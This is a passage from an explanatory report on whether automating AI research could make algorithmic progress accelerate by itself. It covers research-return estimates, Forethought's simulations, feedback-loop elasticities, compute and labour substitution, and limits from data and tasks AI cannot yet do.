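| 1 | 1 month | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 months |
| 0.5 | 1 month | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 months |

The drop from eight months to one is a one-off speed-up that happens whatever r is. Acceleration sustains itself, with AI's own contribution continuing to shorten the doubling time, only when r is 2. When r is 0.5, the first three doublings take seven months in total, and the fourth takes eight months, which is the old pace. After those seven months, algorithms are eight times as efficient, a gain that would have taken two years at the old pace.

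With r at 2, doubling times shrink so fast that efficiency becomes infinite after 3.4 months, which economists call a singularity. Real algorithms would run into some limit first. Doubling times also change much more gradually if λ is small. With λ at 0.3, the fifth doubling takes 0.66 months when r is 2 and 2.3 months when r is 0.5.

A measured speed-up is therefore poor evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but that doubling would look the same at first with any of these values of r.

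### Simulating full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates this loop many times, drawing each unknown from a range of plausible values. Each run begins when a company can replace every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and chips stay fixed from then on.

Having 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, would provide 900 times as much labour. Progress would speed up far less, because experiments still need computing power and researchers working in parallel duplicate work. In Forethought's formula, the faster thinking makes progress 5.5 times as fast and the extra researchers multiply that by only 2.8, for a total speedup of about 15 times. Surveys of a few AI researchers led to estimates between 10 and 28. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, with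 a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy gains.

Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. This r counts only thinking, because the computing power for experiments is constant. The range is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and 58 per cent of it lies above 1, which is why Forethought estimates about a 60 per cent chance that progress will accelerate further after the initial speed-up.

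The acceleration can't last forever because the simulation caps efficiency. Forethought assumes that training the first AI able to automate research takes about 10,000 times as many operations as a human brain performs while growing up. It then guesses how much more efficient than the brain a perfect learner could be, for instance by studying better material or using learning rules that nerve cells can't. Allowing for uncertainty in both steps, it puts the cap between 6 and 16 powers of ten away. The largest well-documented gain in training efficiency so far is about 100-fold, or two powers of ten.

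As efficiency approaches the ceiling, r falls steadily to zero. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. At the median ceiling, that is a gain of about 70-fold. Even before that point, each doubling speeds up the pace by less than 4 per cent. So with every input at its median, the simulation produces a large initial jump followed by a weak and fairly short acceleration.

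Forethought reports its results in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate. It assumes that software, which includes algorithms and data, has provided half of that progress, so three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The last column below shows, from a separate calculation, how likely each result would be if the initial speed-up stayed constant.

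| Progress and time taken | Forethought's simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more within one year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more within one year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more within four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more within four months | 12% | 0% |

The odds for a full year depend almost entirely on the guess about the initial speed-up, because simulations that accelerate afterwards roughly cancel out those that slow down. Self-sustaining acceleration matters much more for the four-month results, since even a 32-fold speed-up isn't enough for ten years of progress in four months.

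Forethought also tried a version in which accelerating progress forces companies to shorten their training runs, and the results barely changed. In another version, where AI's help builds up gradually over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent, probably because this version also starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

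### More researchers or smarter ones?

Estimates of r come from fields that added people of ordinary human ability, so they may not apply well to researchers who are smarter than any person. A highly capable AI might make discoveries in a month that no number of average researchers could make in the same time.

Forethought replies by converting gains in ability into numbers of researchers. If a slightly better model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, the improvement counts as one doubling. Forethought cites small machine-learning experiments in which doubling a model's effective training compute was equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies. Studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, and Forethought uses 2.

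The simulation applies this conversion again at every step. It assumes that each further step in ability helps as much as the last, not that a crowd of average researchers can match a genius. This assumption could be too pessimistic, because the first AI to surpass all human researchers might find many ideas that are easy for it but that everyone before it had missed. It could also be too optimistic, if greater ability is of little use without more experiments.

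Much of the case for acceleration depends on this conversion. Without the doubling for ability, Forethought's other adjustments to the computer-vision estimate would give a median r of about 0.6 instead of 1.2. If the range around the median stayed as wide, the chance of further acceleration would fall from about 60 to 27 per cent.

### How strong is the loop now?

People still do much of the research, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency doesn't yet raise research effort by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues measure the present feedback loop by multiplying three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure AI capability.

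| Link in the loop | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| From research to algorithms | Percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort (r) | 1 |
| From algorithms to capabilities | ECI points gained when efficiency rises 2.7-fold (one natural-log unit) | 6.5 |
| From capabilities to research | Extra research effort from one more ECI point | unknown |

The 6.5 comes from comparing the scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. It assumes that better algorithms raise a model's score as much as the same proportional increase in compute would. Doubling efficiency then raises the score by about 4.5 ECI points.

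Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of the three links exceeds 1. The first two are 1 and 6.5, so the third must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

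Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by starting in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (ln 4 / 16).

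At 9 per cent, the product of the three links is about 0.56. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then leads to a further 0.56 per cent, which leads to another 0.32 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. The feedback could therefore eventually more than double the algorithmic progress that companies get from hiring people and buying chips. But it is too weak to sustain itself, so progress would still slow if the number of people and chips stopped growing.

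The 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also describes only how much faster people work, while research effort includes experiment compute as well. If labour contributes a third of research effort, as its share of spending suggests, the same survey implies only about 3 per cent per point.

The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on r. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold while effort triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. If r is 0.8, the threshold rises to 19 per cent. Better measurements of algorithmic progress could therefore change the conclusion even if AI's usefulness to researchers stayed the same.

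### What the autumn of 2026 changes

Cunningham and colleagues expect the third link to strengthen because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Their paper appeared before METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Cotra inferred a labour uplift of about 10.

A rough update, which is not in their paper, barely changes the average. The top ECI score has been rising about 14 points a year, or about 23 points between February 2025 and October 2026. A 10-fold uplift over 23 points works out to 10 per cent per point.

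The most recent points matter more for what happens next, but the evidence on them is much less clear. If the uplift rose from 4 in spring to 10 in October while scores rose 7 points, each point added 13 per cent. If it rose from 1.55, Greenblatt's spring estimate, each point added 27 per cent. Both figures halve if Anthropic's models were improving at twice the usual rate. If labour provides only 55 per cent of research effort, as in Greenblatt's formula, the range across all these cases is about 4 to 15 per cent, and its top just reaches the threshold.

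Even that range may exaggerate the rise, because the estimates were made in different ways. The spring figures come from a survey and one person's judgement, while the October figure is inferred from the overall pace of progress.

Cunningham and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the third link without surveys. They treat AI labour as the number of AI researchers multiplied by their quality. Older estimates of how far a better model can replace extra computing suggest that one ECI point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying this by AI labour's share of research spending gives the increase in research effort. If the share is 20 per cent, each point adds 3 to 6 per cent to research effort. For each point to add 15 per cent, AI labour would have to make up at least half of all research spending.

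No company publishes this share of spending, and the estimates of quality are out of date and combine studies of different tasks. The share would still be a useful warning sign. By this formula, a laboratory that spends far more on people and experiments than on AI labour is well below the threshold.

In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The forecasts are compatible, because progress could still slow down after AI had completely automated research, if r were below 1.

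### Adding chips and money to the loop

AI can also improve the chips it runs on, and its earnings can pay for more of them. These additional feedback loops can make progress accelerate even where software improvements alone would not.

Suppose 1 per cent more research effort eventually improves software by 0.6 per cent and chips by the same amount. Neither field could sustain acceleration by itself. But if AI does the research in both, 1 per cent better software and 1 per cent better chips together add 2 per cent to the effective number of AI researchers. That extra effort improves each field by 1.2 per cent, more than the initial 1 per cent, so progress speeds up.

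In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive the general condition for explosive growth in a network of research fields that help one another. It occurs if technological and economic feedback are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Technological feedback is progress in one field helping research in another, and economic feedback is higher output leading to more spending on research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of the work in other fields led to a singularity within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do would not prevent this if automation spread fast enough.

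Chip research is a promising addition to the loop because its returns have been high. Bloom and colleagues' data imply an r of about 5 for chip density, far above most estimates for AI algorithms. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 per cent chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65 per cent for improving chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. But the chip loops are slower, since a company can adopt a new algorithm much sooner than anyone can build a chip factory.

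Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include money. The software loop contributes 0.56, so the economic loops would have to contribute the remaining 0.44. If computing provides two thirds of research effort and spending on computing rises in line with income, each ECI point would have to raise income by about 4 per cent to meet the condition.

The economy as a whole is far from that. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, more than 5,000 executives expected AI to raise their companies' output by an average of 0.8 per cent over three years. At 14 ECI points a year, that is about 0.02 per cent more output per point.

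AI companies' revenue, by contrast, has roughly tripled each year, which is about 8 per cent per ECI point. Some of that growth would have happened without better models, as customers learned to use the existing ones, so the true effect of a point is lower. It might still be enough to close the gap for a while. But AI companies can only grow this much faster than the economy while they are a small part of it. The loop is also weaker for the whole industry than for a single company if everyone's orders push up the price of chips.

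### Growth spurts

Acceleration may also be brief because AI helps with some parts of training much more than others. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, half of it for steps that AI can improve and half for steps it can't. If AI cuts the cost of the first half by a factor of ten, the total falls to $55 million. Cutting it by a factor of a hundred only lowers the total to $50.5 million. The other half still costs $50 million, so training can't become more than twice as efficient until someone improves those steps too.

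Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. Some parts of training also have little room to improve. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, its speed can at most double. The researchers expect the largest boosts where checking a result takes little time and compute, as in making a finished model run faster. They expect smaller boosts for new model architectures, because testing them takes long and expensive training runs.

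Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion from a different direction. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them but pick slowly, while a robot picks quickly but only reaches the lower branches. The apples left on the tree are:

apples left = h · e^(−human effort − robot effort) + (1 − h) · e^(−human effort)

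Here h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and a picker's effort is spending multiplied by how fast that picker finds apples. Robot effort appears only in the first term, so it can't reduce the second.

Suppose the robot can reach 40 per cent of the apples and people have already picked half the tree evenly. Of every 100 apples the tree started with, 20 low ones and 30 high ones remain. The robot quickly picks the 20 low ones, leaving nothing for a second robot to pick. People then keep picking the remaining 30 at the same percentage rate as before. The robot has brought progress forward once without changing the long-run pace.

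The idea production function describes the state of the field with one number, efficiency, so it can't represent how hard the remaining improvements are. Two algorithms can be equally efficient even if one still has many easy improvements left and the other has only difficult ones. AI would speed up work on the first far more than on the second.

Evidence from early 2026 fits the apple-picking model well. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, let an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed these improvements but did not consider them novel research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two improvements found with AI saved about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent of the training time, compared with 21 per cent for Muon, a training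 method that people invented.

METR then measured the cost of such gains. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people who worked on the speedrun estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. An agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The models used are now several generations old, but agents still did poorly in Epoch AI's later InnovationEval test.

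Each better model brings new ideas within reach and causes another jump in progress. If those ideas also help build a better next model, the process can sustain itself, provided enough ideas lie just beyond the current model's reach. For example, if 100 ideas improve the model enough to find 120 more, the next round at the same ratio yields 144, and the rounds keep growing. If the first 100 lead to only 80 more, the next round yields 64, and the rounds keep shrinking.

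Nobody knows how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of current models. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release models often, people's discoveries open up new easy gains, and AI also helps people work faster. A series of one-off jumps could therefore look to outsiders like steady acceleration, as long as each new model could find improvements that the last one could not.

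### Faster on benchmarks than in the economy

The loop can sustain itself even if AI improves only at the skills used in AI research. Many of those skills involve tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing fast code or lowering a model's error. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Software and mathematics could advance very quickly while AI improved much more slowly at work where success is hard to measure.

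Progress in broad abilities speeds up only if those abilities keep benefiting enough from better algorithms. Suppose each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2 per cent but makes broad abilities 0.3 per cent less responsive to further gains. The growth rate of broad abilities then falls by about 0.1 per cent with each gain, so they improve more and more slowly even as algorithms improve faster and faster. This could happen if broad abilities depend on data that AI can't easily produce.

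The available measurements would probably detect a narrow acceleration first, because the ECI and METR's estimate for Anthropic both rely on benchmarks. Neither measures whether AI is also improving faster at judging which research directions are worth pursuing, a skill that major breakthroughs may require.

A narrow acceleration could still turn into a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn from very few examples and keep learning while people use them. These models could pick up poorly defined work on the job, much as a new employee does.

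## Would compute or data become the limit instead of researchers?

Compute would probably become the main limit on progress if AI took over the research and companies stopped adding chips. How much it would limit progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments, and the only direct estimates for AI companies support opposite conclusions. Data shortages, or research tasks that AI still can't do, could also slow progress.

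### More researchers with the same chips

A delivery company with ten drivers and one van gains almost nothing by hiring another driver. Drivers and vans are complements, meaning more of one is of little use without more of the other. Gas and electric heating are substitutes, because a household with less of one can stay warm by using more of the other.

Research labour and experiment compute could be substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if researchers can make up for scarce chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If only a large experiment can show whether an idea works, they are complements, and extra researchers mostly lengthen the queue for chips.

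Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. For example, if wages rise 1 per cent relative to the price of compute and a laboratory responds by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1, a laboratory spends a fixed share of its budget on each input whatever the prices. The usual formula is:

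research effort = [s · L^ρ + (1 − s) · K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is research labour and K is experiment compute, both set to 1 at today's level, and s is labour's share of spending today. When σ is 1, the formula becomes L^s · K^(1−s). With s at one third and compute fixed, more labour multiplies research effort by these factors:

| σ | Relationship | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
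|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Complements | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | Weaker complements | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 1 | Fixed spending shares | 2.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | Easy substitutes | 3.2 | 175 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, the best case is only a little over twice as good as the worst, but with a thousand times the labour it is more than a hundred times as good. We can therefore learn little from modest changes in staff about what a huge number of AI researchers could do with today's chips.

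### How fixed compute changes the threshold

In the simplest model of automated research, progress accelerates by itself if the return to research, r, is above 1. That model assumes research effort doubles whenever efficiency doubles. With fixed spending shares and a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency doubles only the AI labour, so effort rises in proportion to A^s. The idea production function then becomes:

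growth rate of A = constant · A^(s·λ − β)

Growth speeds up only if s·λ is larger than β, or equivalently if s·r is larger than 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill make this correction with a labour share of one third, which lowers their r for OpenAI from 0.96 to 0.32 and their highest central estimate from 1.9 to about 0.6. At that share, r would have to exceed 3 for growth to speed up. With the labour exponent of 0.55 that Greenblatt proposed, it would have to exceed 1.8.

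Suppose r is 0.96, λ is 1 and automation has cut the time for the first doubling of efficiency from eight months to one. If research labour were the only input, each further doubling would take just 3 per cent longer than the one before. With compute fixed and labour's share at one third, each would take 63 per cent longer than the one before, so the fifth doubling would take seven months and the sixth nearly a year. The initial eightfold speed-up would also be much harder to achieve, because it would require 512 times as much labour.

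The threshold also depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive growth on a fixed number of chips:

| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times labour's share is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is below zero, so ideas get easier to find |

If β were below zero, a fixed team of human researchers could already make progress accelerate without limit, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. But these conditions describe the long run. If σ is only slightly below 1, progress could speed up for a while before the shortage of compute stopped it.

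Companies are still adding chips, so a complete freeze is an extreme case. If the number of AI researchers grows with both efficiency and compute, and spending shares are fixed, then in the long run:

growth of efficiency = r / (1 − s·r) × growth of compute

With r at 0.96 and labour's share at one third, the multiplier is 1.4. If compute grew 3.3-fold a year, algorithms could improve 5.4-fold a year, faster than the usual estimate of 3-fold for the past. If compute grew only 1.8-fold a year, as forecasts of slower capital spending imply, algorithms could improve 2.3-fold a year. Automation would therefore speed up progress for a given growth in compute, but the rate of progress would still depend on that growth.

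### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each, they gathered staff numbers, average pay, research compute and the rental price of chips per operation. If a company picks the cheapest mix of staff and chips for its research, then:

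ln(compute per employee) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

So σ is the slope of a line through the data. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The slope was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make compute and labour easy substitutes. At that value, a company uses six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute relative to labour halves.

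Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. They replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is research compute divided by training compute. In the same example, if training runs also grow sixfold, the company runs no more of these experiments per employee than before. Each one costs three times as much relative to a wage, because it takes six times the compute at half the price. If companies still run as many experiments per employee at the higher cost, extra staff are probably a poor substitute for experiments.

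With this change, the estimate of σ dropped to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

The second result depends on a very poorly supported assumption. The companies' research compute was mostly unknown, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the data can't show how companies changed that number in response to prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

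The first result is also fragile. With data from 2020 onwards, σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which doesn't rule out complements. Calculating compute prices differently gives a σ of 0.89, just inside the range for complements. If raw compute were the right measure of experiments, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed σ, but it changed the answer completely.

Past progress is evidence against a σ as low as zero. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell over the past decade, but algorithmic progress did not slow.

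Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on σ inconclusive. As a cheaper alternative to randomised trials, they suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers would have to be very precise, because with labour's share at one third, doubling the researchers alone raises research effort by 20 per cent if σ is 0.5, 26 per cent if it is 1 and 30 per cent if it is 2.58.

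### What other industries suggest

Elsewhere in the economy, labour and capital are usually complements. Forethought reports estimates that correspond to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, including one of 0.7 for American manufacturing. If labour and compute each provided half of research effort, these values would limit AI progress to between 2 and 100 times today's pace, however many AI researchers a company had. If labour's share were one third, the limit would be between 1.4 and 15 times today's pace.

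Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. The industrial studies usually cover changes of only about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, which the economist Charles Jones has suggested is because people eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in weeks instead of the decades an industry takes.

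Forethought mainly argues that a low ceiling on the pace of progress seems implausible. An unlimited number of extremely capable researchers could improve every part of the training process, design much better experiments and learn more from small ones, so Forethought expects a ceiling of at least 30 times today's pace. This corresponds to a σ of at least 0.83 if labour's share is one half, or 0.89 if it is one third. The argument relies on intuition and conversations with AI researchers, because nobody has observed such a situation.

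According to Forethought, a σ between 0.83 and 1 would make little difference in the early stages of an acceleration. Using Forethought's equal shares, the difference is small with ten times the labour, which makes progress 2.8 times as fast at a σ of 0.83 and 3.2 times as fast at a σ of 1. But it is already large with a thousand times the labour, when the figures are 10 and 32. Forethought very tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

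### Methods that need large models

Fixed compute would be a tighter limit if the best new methods help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to methods that save more compute as models grow. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could discover another such method but get little benefit from it.

They might also fail to discover it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method that seems to do little for a small model, or even makes it worse, can still be a large improvement at greater scale. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, describes University of Chicago research that found that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

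An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues shows how this could stop progress. In the usual formula, a model's capability C is the quality of its algorithms A multiplied by its training compute T. They compare this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms help only until A reaches T, the available compute. Suppose T is 100 and A is 50, which gives a C of 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles C to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, although the usual formula would give 100,000. If T then doubles to 200, C quadruples to 40,000, because the larger training run can also use more of the algorithmic improvement.

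In this alternative, once algorithms are ahead of compute, measured efficiency (C divided by T) equals T, so it rises with every larger training run even without new discoveries.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic reading of the same evidence. Researchers may have developed methods for large models *because* compute was growing. They had little reason to look for algorithms that no existing computer could run efficiently, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might search for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

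The slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale would then understate what is possible, because the best-funded laboratories were working on something else. We can't settle this from the historical record, since the companies that did most of the research always expected more compute. A better test would have AI agents spend a large research budget on improving models of a fixed, small size, to see how soon the gains run out.

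### Getting more from the same chips

Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips. In Forethought's example, algorithms improve until a laptop can train a model as large as GPT-3, and every researcher could then run experiments of that size.

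This could undo the effect of fixed compute on the threshold. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in efficiency lets researchers run x per cent more useful experiments. With fixed spending shares, progress then accelerates by itself if:

r · [s + (1 − s) · x] > 1

If x is 1, the condition for progress to sustain its own acceleration is again that r is above 1. With r at 1.4 and labour's share at one third, x has to be at least 0.57. With r at 0.96, the condition isn't met even if x is 1.

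The value of x depends on which experiments are useful. Whitfill and Wu note that an algorithmic advance improves research runs and the final training run by the same proportion. A company that uses the advance to train a better final model can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. So x is close to 1 if experiments on models of fixed ability stay informative, and close to 0 if researchers have to keep testing at the frontier.

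Small runs can sometimes stand in for large ones. According to Forethought, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. But that prediction was about how an existing approach would scale. Choosing between two new methods is harder if one outperforms the other only in large models. In Whitfill and Wu's model, learning from runs a thousandth of the size speeds up progress but doesn't change the condition for explosive growth. To change that condition, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs.

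AI researchers could also waste fewer experiments. They could find errors in the code before a run starts, stop the run once the answer is clear and compare each result with everything the laboratory already knows. Cunningham and colleagues cite some evidence that AI can make good research decisions. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview's decisions beat those of human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. But once every experiment is well chosen, there is nothing more to gain from choosing better, and harder problems will again require more experiments.

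Some improvements need few large experiments. Developers can write better instructions for a finished model, give it tools, or train it a little further for a particular task. Forethought argues that a shortage of compute would stop an acceleration only if it blocked every such route. But each route may offer only limited gains without a better underlying model.

Training time is a separate constraint, because even a company with unlimited researchers has to wait for a run to finish. Forethought expects companies to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten their runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make training three times as fast while still providing ten times the effective compute. Each new model would then be less capable than a full-length run could have made it.

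Compute does not yet seem to be stopping the acceleration at Anthropic. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to progress there speeding up further over the next year. METR also expected no significant shortage of experiment compute in that period, which Tadepalli attributes to Anthropic's ability to expand its experiment compute as its researchers become more productive. METR's finding is therefore good evidence against a bottleneck in 2027 if Anthropic keeps adding chips, but it doesn't show what would happen if the company couldn't.

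### Could data run short?

Models also need data, and a shortage of good data could stop capabilities from improving even if companies had plenty of chips. Forethought replies that software progress means reaching the same capability with less data as well as less compute, so a forecast that assumes past software progress will continue doesn't need the amount of data to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar argument from the 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, that most algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from the same data.

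This reply is weaker if much of the measured progress came from better data, as Millidge argues. In that case, companies relied on people to write, select and check new material, and the supply of that work can't double every few weeks. Ho and Whitfill say evidence for this view could lower their estimate of the chance of a software-driven explosion.

Whether data becomes the limit depends a lot on whether AI can produce it. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of pretraining text gives only a one-time boost, but that companies may be able to keep expanding the supply of post-training data. AI systems could design tasks for later models to practise on. This should be easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. For work such as running a business, a useful example may require months of real events, which more chips would not speed up.

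### The tasks AI can't do

The remaining human tasks could limit progress before compute does, just as the steps that AI can't improve limit the savings in a training run. Charles Jones calls such slow steps weak links in his 2026 work on AI and economic growth. Because of them, automating the last tasks is far more valuable than automating the earlier ones. If AI can do 90 per cent of the work on a project, the project can go at most 10 times as fast, but at 99 per cent the limit is 100 times.

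The most obvious weak link is taste, the researchers' term for judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Debugging may have been another. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI models released in spring 2026 generally outperformed people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. The newest models may already be better at debugging.

A better model can remove weak links in human work, but not a shortage of chips. When an AI system learns to debug or to choose good research directions, it takes over one more step, leaving less for people to do. If it eventually takes over every step, the pace of progress will depend on how many experiments the chips can run and how much the AI learns from each one.
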